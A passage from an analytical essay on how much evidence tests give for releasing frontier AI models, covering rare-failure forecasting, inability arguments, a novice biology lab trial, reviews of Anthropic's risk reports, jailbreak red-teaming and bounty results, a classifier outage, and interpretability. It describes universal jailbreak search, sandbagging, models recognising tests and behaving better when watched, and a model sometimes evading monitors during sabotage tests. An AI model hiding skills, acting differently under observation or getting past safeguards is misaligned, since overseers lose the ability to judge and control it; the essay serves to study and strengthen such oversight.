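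Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with questions about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst case in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

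These results are useful, but they depend on strong assumptions. Future questions must come from the same source as the test questions, which won't be the case when attackers adapt to the model. The straight-line pattern must also continue beyond the data, and the experiments checked it over at most a thousandfold increase in scale. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular dangerous sentence, because counting every dangerous reply would have taken too many samples.

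Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives dangerous replies, with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary testing. They altered the model's internal activity to make it unsafe, collected dangerous replies from this altered version, and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version gives a certain reply 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000 times, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

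They also showed that a single reply per question can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Harmless-looking changes in wording could raise the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Rewordings of one question can therefore be worth testing, even though they often add little on the mathematics benchmark. Testers need to measure the correlation instead of guessing it.

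Another shortcut is to test more where failures are common and reweight the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that one number in the question often accounted for over 80% of a model's errors on families of simple mathematics problems. By concentrating on such questions, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs for the same precision. Without a shortcut, estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes ten million runs, far more than the 300,000 failure-free runs that would show the rate is lower than that. But Kim and colleagues had to leave out cases with too few observed failures, the cases that most resemble a rare catastrophe.

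A third approach searches for the rare event in stages. The tester finds the most extreme tenth of responses, generates more like them, finds the most extreme tenth of those, and so on, reaching one-in-a-million responses after six steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method to study excessively long replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' internals. However, their prompts were artificial strings of words, and they warn against treating the resulting probabilities as rates in real use.

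When a failure could be catastrophic, wrongly estimating its probability as zero is more dangerous than overestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on very small models for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that caused the event often found none for the rarest events, so they estimated the probability as exactly zero. Another method tended to overestimate.

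Developers might also make models easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training a model so that the extreme value method gives accurate forecasts of its worst behaviour on a larger set of tasks. That could be valuable if the forecasts were also accurate in real use, although some failures would be unacceptable even if they were predictable.

Most of these methods need milder or more common failures. A model that behaves perfectly until it sees a particular code word may produce no near misses, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from and nothing to guide a search. A million clean conversations without the code word would then be no evidence about how the model behaves when the word appears.

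## Whether tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability

A model that fails a test for a dangerous capability may lack the skill, but it may also have failed because the testers gave it a poor prompt or too few tools, or conceivably because it held back on purpose. Failure therefore proves only that the model didn't do the task under those conditions. Since success does prove ability, a test score is a lower bound on what the model can do, but a release decision depends on an upper bound.

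To conclude from a low test score that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer needs evidence beyond the score itself. The developer has to show that the testers brought out nearly everything the model can do, that the tasks were easier than a real attack, and that the model was not deliberately underperforming.

Doubt about the testers' methods limits how much evidence a model's failure on a test can provide. If the methods are so weak that a dangerous model would also fail 10% of the time, a failure has a likelihood ratio of at most 10 in favor of the model lacking the capability. A release whose potential harm is 1,000 times its benefit could need a ratio of 111. Adding more tasks of the same kind won't help if the same weak methods would affect those results too.

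### The UK template for an inability argument

A developer makes an inability argument when it calls a model safe because the model couldn't do the harm even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for an inability argument about hacking. It came from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable hacking risk, and divides it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test. It also lists "defeaters", ways a claim could turn out to be false.

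| Step | What the developer claims | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | It has identified the easiest serious attacks, such as a technical non-expert breaking into critical infrastructure | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
| Tasks | A model that fails these tasks couldn't help with those attacks | Testers may choose tasks the model does badly, or miss how skills combine |
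| Pass mark | A score below the mark means no real help to the attacker | People in a study may not try as hard as real attackers |
| Elicitation | Testers brought out the model's full ability | Attackers may have better techniques or private training data |
| Effort | The model didn't underperform on purpose | Further training may fail to bring out a hidden skill |

The example tasks are puzzles where the solver must find a piece of text hidden in a practice computer system. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how well people do on the same puzzles. Suppose non-experts with internet access solve 10% of them and apprentices in cybersecurity solve 40%. If non-experts using the model solve fewer than 40%, the developer can claim that the model doesn't raise them to an apprentice's level.

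A developer who concentrates on the easiest attacks doesn't have to list every possible one. Goemans and colleagues reason that if a model can't help a beginner with the simplest harmful attack, it probably can't help with harder ones. This inference is less safe because the tasks that are hard for models often differ from those that are hard for people. A model could fail a puzzle that an apprentice finds easy and still be useful for something most experts find difficult.

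The argument also covers only known kinds of attack, because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of. For new kinds, the template relies on monitoring the model after release and taking it offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could occur before anyone responds, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

They stated the limit on risk in words, because they thought nobody could reliably connect test scores to a probability of harm.

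### How hard testers have to try

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. How much elicitation a test needs depends on the attacker. A beginner will probably type questions into a chat window, but a government's hackers could retrain a stolen model on a private collection of software flaws.

For the more demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues want testers to give the model tools such as a web browser, connect it to software that lets it work as an agent, and train it on examples of similar tasks. They say testers should keep improving this setup on practice tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work helps little. Independent reviewers should then be able to read the records of individual attempts.

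That is a sensible stopping rule, but it shows only that these testers have run out of ideas. Somebody may find a better technique a month later, so the template recommends conservative pass marks.

A model's failure is most convincing when the task is much easier than the real attack, but as models improve, they start to pass the easy tasks. The developer then has to use harder ones, and failing those is less reassuring because a model could fail a task harder than a real attack and still be dangerous. Once models pass nearly every task, the test is "saturated" and again gives only a lower bound on capability, which more elicitation can't change.

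### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". A model could spoil a test this way only if it recognised the test, had some reason to do badly, and could hide its skill from testers trying to bring it out.

By 2026 the first condition was common, as OpenAI's study of replayed conversations found with GPT-5.2. But that study measured how well the model can tell tests from real use when asked, not how often it considers the question unprompted.

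Recognising a test does not show that a model is doing badly on purpose. Students usually try harder when they know they are being examined. Recognition is a more direct problem in tests of behaviour, such as whether a model lies, because a model may behave well only while it thinks someone is checking.

Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that existing models were very unlikely to be able to sandbag. Models have become much better at related skills since then. OpenAI's Astra, for example, could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was not good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence, but warned that more capable models might be better able to subvert its tests.

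The main remedy is to train the model on correct solutions to similar tasks. If the model has been hiding a skill, its scores should jump after a little training, because the training directly rewards good answers. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model would need a sudden leap in ability to resist this training, and that developers can watch for such a leap by tracking how earlier models in the same family improved. The remedy can fail if the examples are poor or if they demonstrate a different method from the one the model would use.

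### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Testing a model on its own also does not show whether people could use its answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that question in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

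For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could work four hours a day on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The researchers who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

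The AI group did better on some of the other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached every step but one. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

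### What the trial could and couldn't exclude

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times.

The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from a success rate of 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

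A result of four successes against five is about 2.4 times as likely if the models made no difference as if they doubled the odds of success, and about six times as likely as if they tripled them. Both likelihood ratios are far below the 111 that a high-stakes release might need.

Hong and colleagues got a more precise estimate by combining all five tasks, an analysis they decided on only after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore reasonably good evidence against an increase of more than about 2.6 times, but weak evidence against a doubling.

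Whether that is reassuring depends on how much uplift a developer will tolerate. Anthropic's limit for acceptable uplift in planning a biological weapon was 2.8 times, just above the top of the range, though it applied to written plans, not laboratory work. Multiplying a 6.6% success rate by 2.62 adds almost 11 percentage points. The earlier example allowed a model to add only one in 20,000 to an attempt's chance of success, which is about 2,000 times smaller than that increase.

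A non-significant result alone can't justify releasing a model. The usual significance test starts by assuming that the model makes no difference, which puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects danger. Treating a non-significant result as proof of safety would also reward bad research, since a trial with ten participants would give that result for almost any model.

Drug companies face the opposite burden when they want to show that a new medicine is not much worse than an old one. They state the largest acceptable difference in advance, and the whole confidence interval has to fall within it. An AI developer could likewise set a maximum acceptable uplift before the trial. If the maximum were 1.5 times and the models made no difference, a trial with completion rates this low would need about 1,350 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the uplift was below the maximum.

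The trial meets some conditions of an inability argument better than others. The tasks were easier than a real attack because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into a single project. But elicitation was modest. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Someone more skilled with these tools might have got more help from them, although the people who used them most did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

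They still found, as tests of models alone had not, that models with excellent scores on biology questions didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers. The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the completion rate, and anyone who shared that view should now expect a smaller effect from models of that generation.

However, those models date from mid-2025. Most of the trial used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and models of similar age, and GPT-5 was added only for the last two weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 91% on a virology task where Opus 4 had scored 72%. Anthropic had not repeated with the new model its own trial on planning a biological weapon, so it used the Opus 4 result in its February report. It later judged that another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone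 with basic technical training make a known weapon.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

By February 2026, Anthropic's tests for another danger, automated research, had almost stopped working. The company worries that an AI able to do research without people could speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or between people and AI. It used AI research as its early indicator for other fields, and asked whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that the model could not, and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

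The tests gave little support for the claim that Opus 4.6 lacked the dangerous capability. The model reached or nearly reached the highest possible score on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and estimated, with low confidence, that the pace had been fairly steady for about a year.

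Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it met this threshold. They said it couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

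METR examined this argument with access to some unpublished material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) includes the wording of the survey's possible answers. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The published result would have been the same whether all 16 people had privately put the chance at 45% or at one in 1,000. Under the decision rule for releases, a loss 100 times the gain calls for a chance of danger below about 1%, and the survey had no answer that expressed that much confidence.

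Five of the 16 had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five did not directly answer the question again, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model had not met the threshold. METR objected and expected Anthropic to correct its report.

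There may have been nothing wrong with these conversations. METR, which saw only summaries of them, had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk, so if some of the other 11 had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out.

The survey's framing may also have influenced respondents. Anthropic told them that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and it put the crucial question in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered the framing, the follow-ups and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned about the coarse answers and about whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work, which its own experiments had made it doubt.

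METR's most important objection was to the question itself, because showing that a model can't do a researcher's whole job doesn't rule out AI greatly speeding up research. AI could, for example, write all the code and run all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show it. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Some of this evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so that evidence couldn't have justified the release. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and METR published the review on May 8.

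METR recommended that Anthropic's future surveys offer an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or let people give any percentage. It also recommended surveying more people, reporting how much respondents had used the model, and wording the questions neutrally. METR also suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently Anthropic trains its models and how much it spends on different parts of its research.

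### From "very low" to a crossed threshold

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with "noticeably less conviction" than before, according to an online commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's most concrete tests had become saturated. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it believed the research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident of this than before.

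In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic conceded several of his objections in the August report without changing its conclusions. He noted that Anthropic's independent trust could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not.

Anthropic then gave METR access to its internal data from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rivals speed up (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October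 2026*). METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The finding closely matches one part of Anthropic's definition of automated research, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, reports that by November 10 Anthropic had changed the filing for its share sale from saying that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development to saying that it "has met" it. The item also cites a Financial Times report, from the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut, that the company had activated part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic didn't rewrite the policy to do this, since it still listed July's version as the current one on December 2.

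Anthropic may well have been right in February that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a researcher. But the threshold it crossed within nine months concerned the speed of research, a possibility METR had said the February argument missed. Measuring the actual pace of progress avoids the problems of elicitation and sandbagging, because it records what models contribute to real work rather than what they do in a test. However, it can confirm an acceleration only after it has begun.

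## How much red-teaming shows that safeguards hold

Once a developer can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the case for releasing it depends on the safeguards that keep people from using that capability. Developers test these safeguards by red-teaming, which means searching for jailbreaks, or inputs that get a model to help with something it should refuse. The most worrying are universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic expects that an amateur building a weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be much less useful.

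The rule that n clean tests put a failure rate below about 3/n assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the model will face, but attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of its classifiers, the separate AI filters that read conversations and block dangerous ones. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, staff combined 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks to make 10,000 cases, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. The failure rate would be 0.3% for someone who picked among these cases at random, but an attacker who finds one of the roughly 30 that got through can keep using it, and for that attacker the failure rate might be close to 100%.

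If red-teamers find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find a hole if there was one. If that chance is q, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − q) in favour of the safeguard having no hole. A team with a 50% chance of finding a hole therefore provides a ratio of only 2. A high-stakes release might need a ratio of 111, which requires a 99.1% chance. The value of q depends on the team's skill, time and access as well as the number of attempts.

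### An outside test of four models

Red-teaming can miss a weakness by leaving out a topic, an attack method or a kind of attacker. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) show how much the method matters. In July 2026, their team at the research organisation FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code and online forums, and tried 1,000 random combinations of them on each model, then 500 that experts had put together. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

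| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Only a minimum known |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Only a minimum known |

An expert's attempt was about 12 times as likely to succeed as a random-search attempt against Grok, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini. The experts mostly exploited the same weak points as random search, so random search was useful for locating those points but greatly underestimated how often an expert's attempt would succeed.

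Finding no successes in 1,000 random combinations is good news for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks. It means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of all the combinations work. There were more than 100 million valid combinations, so if the draws were representative, about 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be more powerful. They therefore report only a minimum cost for the two stronger models, and say that passing their test doesn't guarantee security. Failing it is more informative, because it shows that a developer hasn't adopted defences that its rivals already use.

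Red-teaming results also depend on which topics the team tests. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the previous version of Grok and none in Grok 4.5, but the new version did no better in the other four fields. A red team that tested only biology would have reported a big improvement.

### Anthropic's bounty hunters

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how hard people have tried to break its safeguards. It pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and usually asks them for a single strategy that gets the model to answer all eight dangerous questions in a set. The table combines results from its 2025 report and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak counted as "serious" if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

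| Safeguard | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early classifiers, invited testers | 405 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Early classifiers, public challenge | 339 people who got past the first question | Four answered all eight, after 50 hours on average |
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 queries | 13 serious jailbreaks, four of which answered all eight |
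| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 queries | Two serious, one of which answered all eight |
| A cheap filter backed by a better one | 569,000 queries | Five serious, none universal |
| The same idea, adding signals from inside the model | Over 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of the tests. The standard for a "universal" jailbreak also varied, from half the detail an unprotected model gives to nearly all of it. There were also few successful jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues found about half as many serious jailbreaks per query with the combined filter as with separate ones. But if the two systems had been equally vulnerable, a result at least that favourable to the combined filter would have occurred by chance about a quarter of the time.

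The fifth row is the most instructive. Nobody in the bounty program had found a universal jailbreak after 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the program did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The safeguards were already vulnerable during the program, but its participants weren't the right people to find the weakness.

The last system has the best record, but 1,700 hours is only about a month's work for ten people. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a steady rate, 1,700 hours without one shows with 95% confidence that similar testers would need more than about 570 hours on average to find one. A team of ten could put in 570 hours in a week and a half. The 50-hour average from the public challenge is even less useful as a measure of security, because it leaves out the time spent by everyone except the four people who succeeded.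 A single jailbreak is still enough to defeat the safeguards if the finder publishes it.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues examined one attack that cut Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another that cut it to 49%. This is some comfort, though the gap between the two scores suggests other attacks might reduce the model's capability less.

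By February 2026, Anthropic was paying up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month were trying to find one. An unclaimed reward of that size is evidence that finding such a jailbreak costs more than $45,000, at least for people who know about the program and can join it. A cost that high might deter a lone amateur but not a government.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave American and British government teams direct access to its classifiers' scores, so that they could see how close each attempt came to succeeding. According to Anthropic, sustained work with the teams uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would have. Mowshowitz, commenting on the company's August 2026 risk report, concluded that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding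 new jailbreaks than the company's other channels. A clean result is more convincing when the testers know more than a real attacker would, because their q is higher.

### Automated red-teaming against the bounty hunters

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty hunters together, and in October it reported that it had succeeded. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the comparison, which covered bounties on Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. The automated system attacked three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions, giving 24 question-classifier pairs. It beat the best human entry in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

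Using the same questions and classifiers makes this a fair contest in one respect. But comparing the best entries measures how good a single attack can be, and is weak evidence of how many different weaknesses each side found. The system could have won all 24 contests with variations on one idea, while the hunters found ten others that it missed. Anthropic judged the system's findings more substantial "in aggregate", but has not yet published the details behind that judgment. The best human entries may also understate what people can do. In the 2025 challenge, participants usually moved on as soon as an answer passed, and later hunters may have done the same.

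Even so, the result weakens the evidence from the earlier bounties, because paid outsiders had worked for months and missed attacks that a machine could find in two days. Anthropic can now search much harder before each release, but so can an attacker who builds a similar system. Surviving a bounty may therefore no longer be evidence that safeguards would hold against a strong attacker.

### Estimating what is left to find

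A red team that has found some jailbreaks can use them to estimate how many kinds it has missed. The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose testers have recorded 40 successful attacks and sorted them into kinds, and 25 of the 40 are of a kind that they have seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is

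25 / 40 = 62.5%.

We can see why by removing each success from the record in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 39. For 25 of them it doesn't, so those 25 would have been surprises, and a team with this record is still early in its search. With 400 successes and only four one-offs, the estimate would be 1%, and the team would already have listed most of what it could find.

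The 62.5% estimate is the chance that the next success, rather than the next attempt, will be of a new kind. If the 40 successes took 2,000 hours, the team found one every 50 hours and should expect a new kind about every 80 hours. A developer that fixes each kind as it appears should care most about the 80-hour figure.

The estimate also depends on how testers sort attacks into kinds. Someone who puts all 40 attacks into three broad categories might have no category with only one attack, and would then estimate the chance of a surprise at zero. Testers should settle the categories before they calculate the estimate.

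The assumption most likely to fail is that the next successful attack will come from the same source as the earlier ones. It might hold for next week's work by the same team on the same safeguard. But when a developer blocks the familiar methods, attackers have a reason to look for unfamiliar ones, so new kinds of attack should become more common than the formula predicts. An attacker with different skills or tools could start with a completely different set of methods. No estimate based on the bounty hunters' results would have accounted for the experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system.

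Anthropic has some evidence on how much later attacks resemble earlier ones. It divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, trained a classifier on AI-written variations of the attacks in the first half, and tested it on the second half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, so most of the later attacks must have closely resembled the earlier ones. But the people who wrote the second half weren't attacking that classifier, so they had no reason to change their approach.

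Testers may never get past a good safeguard. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, so they have to estimate how likely they were to find a way past it instead.

### The classifiers that weren't running

All of this evidence applies only to safeguards that are switched on. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological weapons classifiers had not been running on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the classifiers, to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, but the vetting was often weak, and Anthropic wrote that even a fairly unsophisticated attacker could probably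 have been hired.

A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewing the classifiers' records would have seen anything wrong. Anthropic later had a model read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62 others.

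There may have been no harm, but the company's assurances had been wrong. In its February report, Anthropic had called the risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low" and said it expected periods with the classifiers down to be rare. By then, the classifiers had been off for the contractors for about nine months. The company regularly sent the same prompts through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that all three blocked the same things, but these checks didn't cover the contractors' platforms. In August it changed the February rating to "low".

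Red-teaming the classifiers could not have revealed this gap, however much was done. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000 but doesn't run on 1% of traffic. If dangerous requests are spread evenly, about 1.1% get through, 11 times as many as the tests imply, and even a perfect filter would only reduce that to 1%. Attackers who learn about the unprotected route can get through much more often than that. Mowshowitz writes that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them. He and Anthropic both worry that there are other such gaps.

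To find such gaps, a developer could draw exchanges at random from all its traffic and check that the classifier had read each one. If 1% of traffic were unprotected, a sample of 300 exchanges would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that was unprotected. But the sample has to come from the raw conversations, since a sample from the classifiers' logs would have missed every one of the 133 million. The developer also needs a list of every route to the model, including deliberate exemptions. In February, Anthropic allowed one life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions, and safety for those users depends on vetting instead of the classifiers.

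### When to stop searching

The main company frameworks set no minimum number of tests, so they give little help in deciding how much red-teaming is enough. Anthropic's 2025 policy did at least describe the attackers. For models that needed its ASL-3 protections, red-teaming had to show that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy tied the red-teaming requirement to a dangerous level of capability, but it didn't specify the hours, skills or money a realistic attacker has.

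Anthropic said in its safeguards report that it couldn't set a precise robustness target because nobody could quantify the underlying risk. This reason is weak because a company can measure how long skilled people take to break a filter without knowing how many terrorists there are.

Anthropic (2026) also links red-teaming to a later threshold in its safety roadmap. It expected its internal red-teaming to be better than its bounty program by the time its models could automate or dramatically speed up research. This plan ties effort to the stakes, but outperforming bounty hunters wouldn't show that the company can find flaws as well as a government could.

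A rule that scales red-teaming to the stakes could start with how much effort attackers might make. For a model that might help with petty fraud, the developer might plan for one person working for a week. For one that might help cause a pandemic, it might plan for ten skilled people working for a year, or about 20,000 hours. In that case, 1,700 hours of testing would be less than a tenth of the attackers' time. Automation could make up some of the difference if the developer's tools are at least as good as the attackers'.

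The developer would also need to measure q, the chance that the red team finds a weakness if there is one. It could make copies of the safeguard, plant a known weakness in each, and see how many the red team finds. If the team finds 18 out of 20, q is about 90%, and finding nothing in the real safeguard has a likelihood ratio of about 10. To show with 95% confidence that q is at least 99.1%, the team would have to find more than 300 planted weaknesses without missing any. Even then, the planted weaknesses might be easier to find than real ones.

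Higher stakes don't necessarily call for proportionally more hours of red-teaming. Suppose that if a hole exists, a team that hasn't found it yet has an even chance of doing so in each 500 hours of work. The likelihood ratio of finding nothing then doubles every 500 hours, so it reaches 111 after about 3,400 hours. If the possible loss were ten times greater, the team would need about 5,100 hours. But if the team would never find 5% of holes, the ratio can't rise above 20 however long it works. To raise it further, the developer needs different testers, better tools or more access for its testers.

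The rule would have to specify when to restart the search. Anthropic generally runs a new bounty before it significantly changes its classifiers, which is a sensible trigger. A new method of attack should also restart the search, and so should a more capable model, because the same hole in the safeguards would then give an attacker access to greater capabilities.

The rule should also cover repair time, because a determined search will usually find a jailbreak. If a new public jailbreak appears every 50 days and takes ten days to fix, attackers have a working jailbreak one day in five. Fixing each one in five days would help as much as halving how often they appear. In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February 2026, it knew of none in the previous six months, but said the jailbreaks it had found privately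 had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. It did not say how often attackers could have a working jailbreak before it would withdraw a model.

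## What looking inside a model adds to the evidence

Bounty hunters and automated attackers judge a model by what it writes. This evidence is weaker if the model can recognise their tests and hold back, so *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) recommends also looking inside the model for signs that it can tell a test from real use.

A developer can look inside a model by recording the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, which researchers call activations. Interpretability is the study of what these numbers represent and how the model uses them. Researchers might find a hidden goal that never affected the model's answers in a test. How much interpretability adds to the case for a release depends on what the researchers claim to have found.

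### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A feature exists | The model's activations differ between tests and real use | A classifier can tell the two apart on new examples |
| The feature causes a behaviour | The model behaves better because it recognises the test | The behaviour changes when researchers suppress the feature |
| An explanation is complete | These features account for everything the model does on a task | The explanation predicts the model's behaviour on every input |
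| Nothing dangerous is present | The model has no hidden goal | A thorough search that would have found one |

A probe is a classifier that reads a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the model has some information, but the model may not be using it. Researchers can test whether it is by steering, which means changing the activations and observing the effect.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that researchers suppressed the activations in Claude Mythos Preview linked to recognising a test, then repeated the company's behavioural tests. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. This is fairly good evidence that recognising tests made the model look slightly better than it was, but much weaker evidence that it had no worse behaviour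 to hide. Anthropic acknowledged having no direct evidence that steering activations would reliably reveal such behaviour.

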